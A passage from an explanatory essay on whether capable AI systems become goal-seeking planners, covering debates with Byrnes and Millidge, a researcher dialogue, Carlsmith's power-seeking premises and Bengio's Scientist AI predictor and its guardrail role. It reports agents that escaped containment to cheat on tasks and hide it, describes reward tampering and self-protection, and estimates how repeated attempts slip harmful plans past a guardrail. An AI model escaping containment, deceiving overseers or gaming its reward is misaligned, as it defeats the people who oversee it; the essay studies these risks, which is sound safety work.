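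The commenter objects that people also invented things by paying attention to results, and their social instincts kept most of them from becoming ruthless. A model that imitates people well enough might keep something like those instincts while it learns. Byrnes answers that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to apply it to a new subject. They therefore disagree mostly about whether imitation can teach a model how to learn. In the illustration, Byrnes's view implies a low q for today's imitators and a share s that grows until it includes every system powerful enough to matter. But developers now also train language models extensively on results, which makes it harder to say which systems the low q applies to.

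Beren Millidge gives a second reason for a low q, arguing that amortized systems should stay close to what they learned in training. CoinRun partly supports this, since the agent did what had worked before, and slightly more varied training helped a lot. But behaviour close to the training data isn't necessarily safe, because training on results can reward deception.

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between two alignment researchers, questions whether systems divide neatly into those that plan and those that don't. One of the researchers, Matt, distinguishes systems that pursue the same goal in every context from those that can pursue goals but whose goals depend on the context. He thinks high capability implies only the second kind, and that the first is much more dangerous.

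Matt's example is an AI that can carry out a six-month research project. It breaks the project into parts, runs experiments and revises its plans. It may know how to hack into a server for more computing power but never consider doing so, because hacking isn't among the methods it has learned to use for research. A system could also look ahead when it plays chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without regard to their effect. Matt suspects that systems become more capable largely by amortizing more kinds of computation, so a very capable system might not search any more than a weaker one.

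The other researcher replies that research constantly requires people to notice what they lack and find a way to get it. An AI that has learned to do this in thousands of situations will probably also do it when it lacks computing power. The researcher adds that any truly original project would include at least ten steps that differ more from the training data than hacking a server does, so a system that could complete those steps should also be able to hack the server. Matt has no refutation, though both admit they are relying on intuition about what counts as "different".

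Recent incidents offer some support for the second researcher. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes cases from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. At least in those cases, the agents did not limit themselves to approved methods. The incidents don't show how often agents had the same opportunity and ignored it, which would be the best evidence for Matt's view.

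If planning varies with context, this affects Carlsmith's third and fourth premises more than the second. Carlsmith already allows for objectives that change with circumstances, and asks only whether a system will seek power in the situations it will actually meet. A system that seeks power in few situations poses less risk per task, but it may perform many tasks. If it seeks power in one task out of 10,000, it will do so about 100 times in a million tasks.

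### A design meant to have no goals

Some researchers want to avoid the problem by building AI that predicts and explains but never pursues goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

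In their Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues reject both of the usual ways of training AI, rewards and imitation. They avoid rewards because people can't specify exactly what they want, and because a system may learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. They add that an agent able to take control of its reward mechanism would get the most reward by doing so and protecting itself from interference. They avoid imitation, which Byrnes considers fairly harmless, because people deceive one another and protect themselves, and a system with ordinary human flaws could be very dangerous if it ran as many copies that exchanged information quickly. A Scientist AI would learn from the same human text by explaining it. From a sentence in which someone claims X, it should learn that the person made the claim and treat whether X is true as a separate question.

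Even a pure predictor can influence events. Suppose a forecast of a 5% chance of a bank run keeps depositors calm, and the real chance is then 5%, but a forecast of 99% causes a panic that raises the real chance to 99%. Both forecasts are accurate. When a forecast equals the real chance p, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. Training that scored the predictor on what happened after people read its forecasts would therefore favour the 99% forecast. Repeated over many forecasts, such training could produce a system that steers events toward predictable outcomes without ever comparing outcomes.

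Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops a more general requirement, consequence invariance, under which training never favours an answer because of its effects on the world. This also rules out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their accuracy in use, since the effects of their answers could then influence which version is chosen.

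The design therefore depends less on the absence of internal search than it first appears to. A network may well need something like internal planning to predict what a chess engine or a scheming person will do, but the safety argument is about whether the network would choose its own answers for their effects. The 2025 proposal's safeguards also include giving the predictor no lasting internal memory, which would at least prevent it from developing a plan over many steps, as the Sokoban agent does.

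The 2026 paper considers the objection that an optimizer with its own goals might emerge inside the predictor even though training never rewarded one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes the main reply, which is that the system would have to coordinate dishonest answers to many separate questions to cause serious harm. Since training doesn't push it toward this, the chance of this happening is extremely small under the paper's stated conditions.

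This reply depends on the errors being independent. As a rough illustration, if a harmful scheme required 20 wrong answers, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong in the required way, all 20 would go wrong together once in 10^20 attempts. But a hidden optimizer would be a common cause of all 20, so the probability could be much higher. The conditions therefore have to make such a common cause unlikely, and the developers have to show that a real training run meets them.

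People could also turn a safe predictor into part of a planner. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that uses one system to propose plans, another to predict their profits and a third to judge whether they are legal. None of these systems pursues profit by itself, but together they plan for it. A Scientist AI could fill the second role by predicting the results of actions for an ordinary search program. LawZero wants separate, inspectable code to handle any actions and a guardrail to withhold answers that seem too risky.

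The predictor would also have to withstand repeated attempts to get a harmful plan past it if it were used as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful plans, and an agent keeps proposing new ones until one passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful plans gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Developers would need to limit the number of attempts or treat repeatedly rejected plans as a warning.

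Bengio launched LawZero, the non-profit behind the Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany, which will pay for more researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin. As of November 2026, it was still building the Scientist AI.
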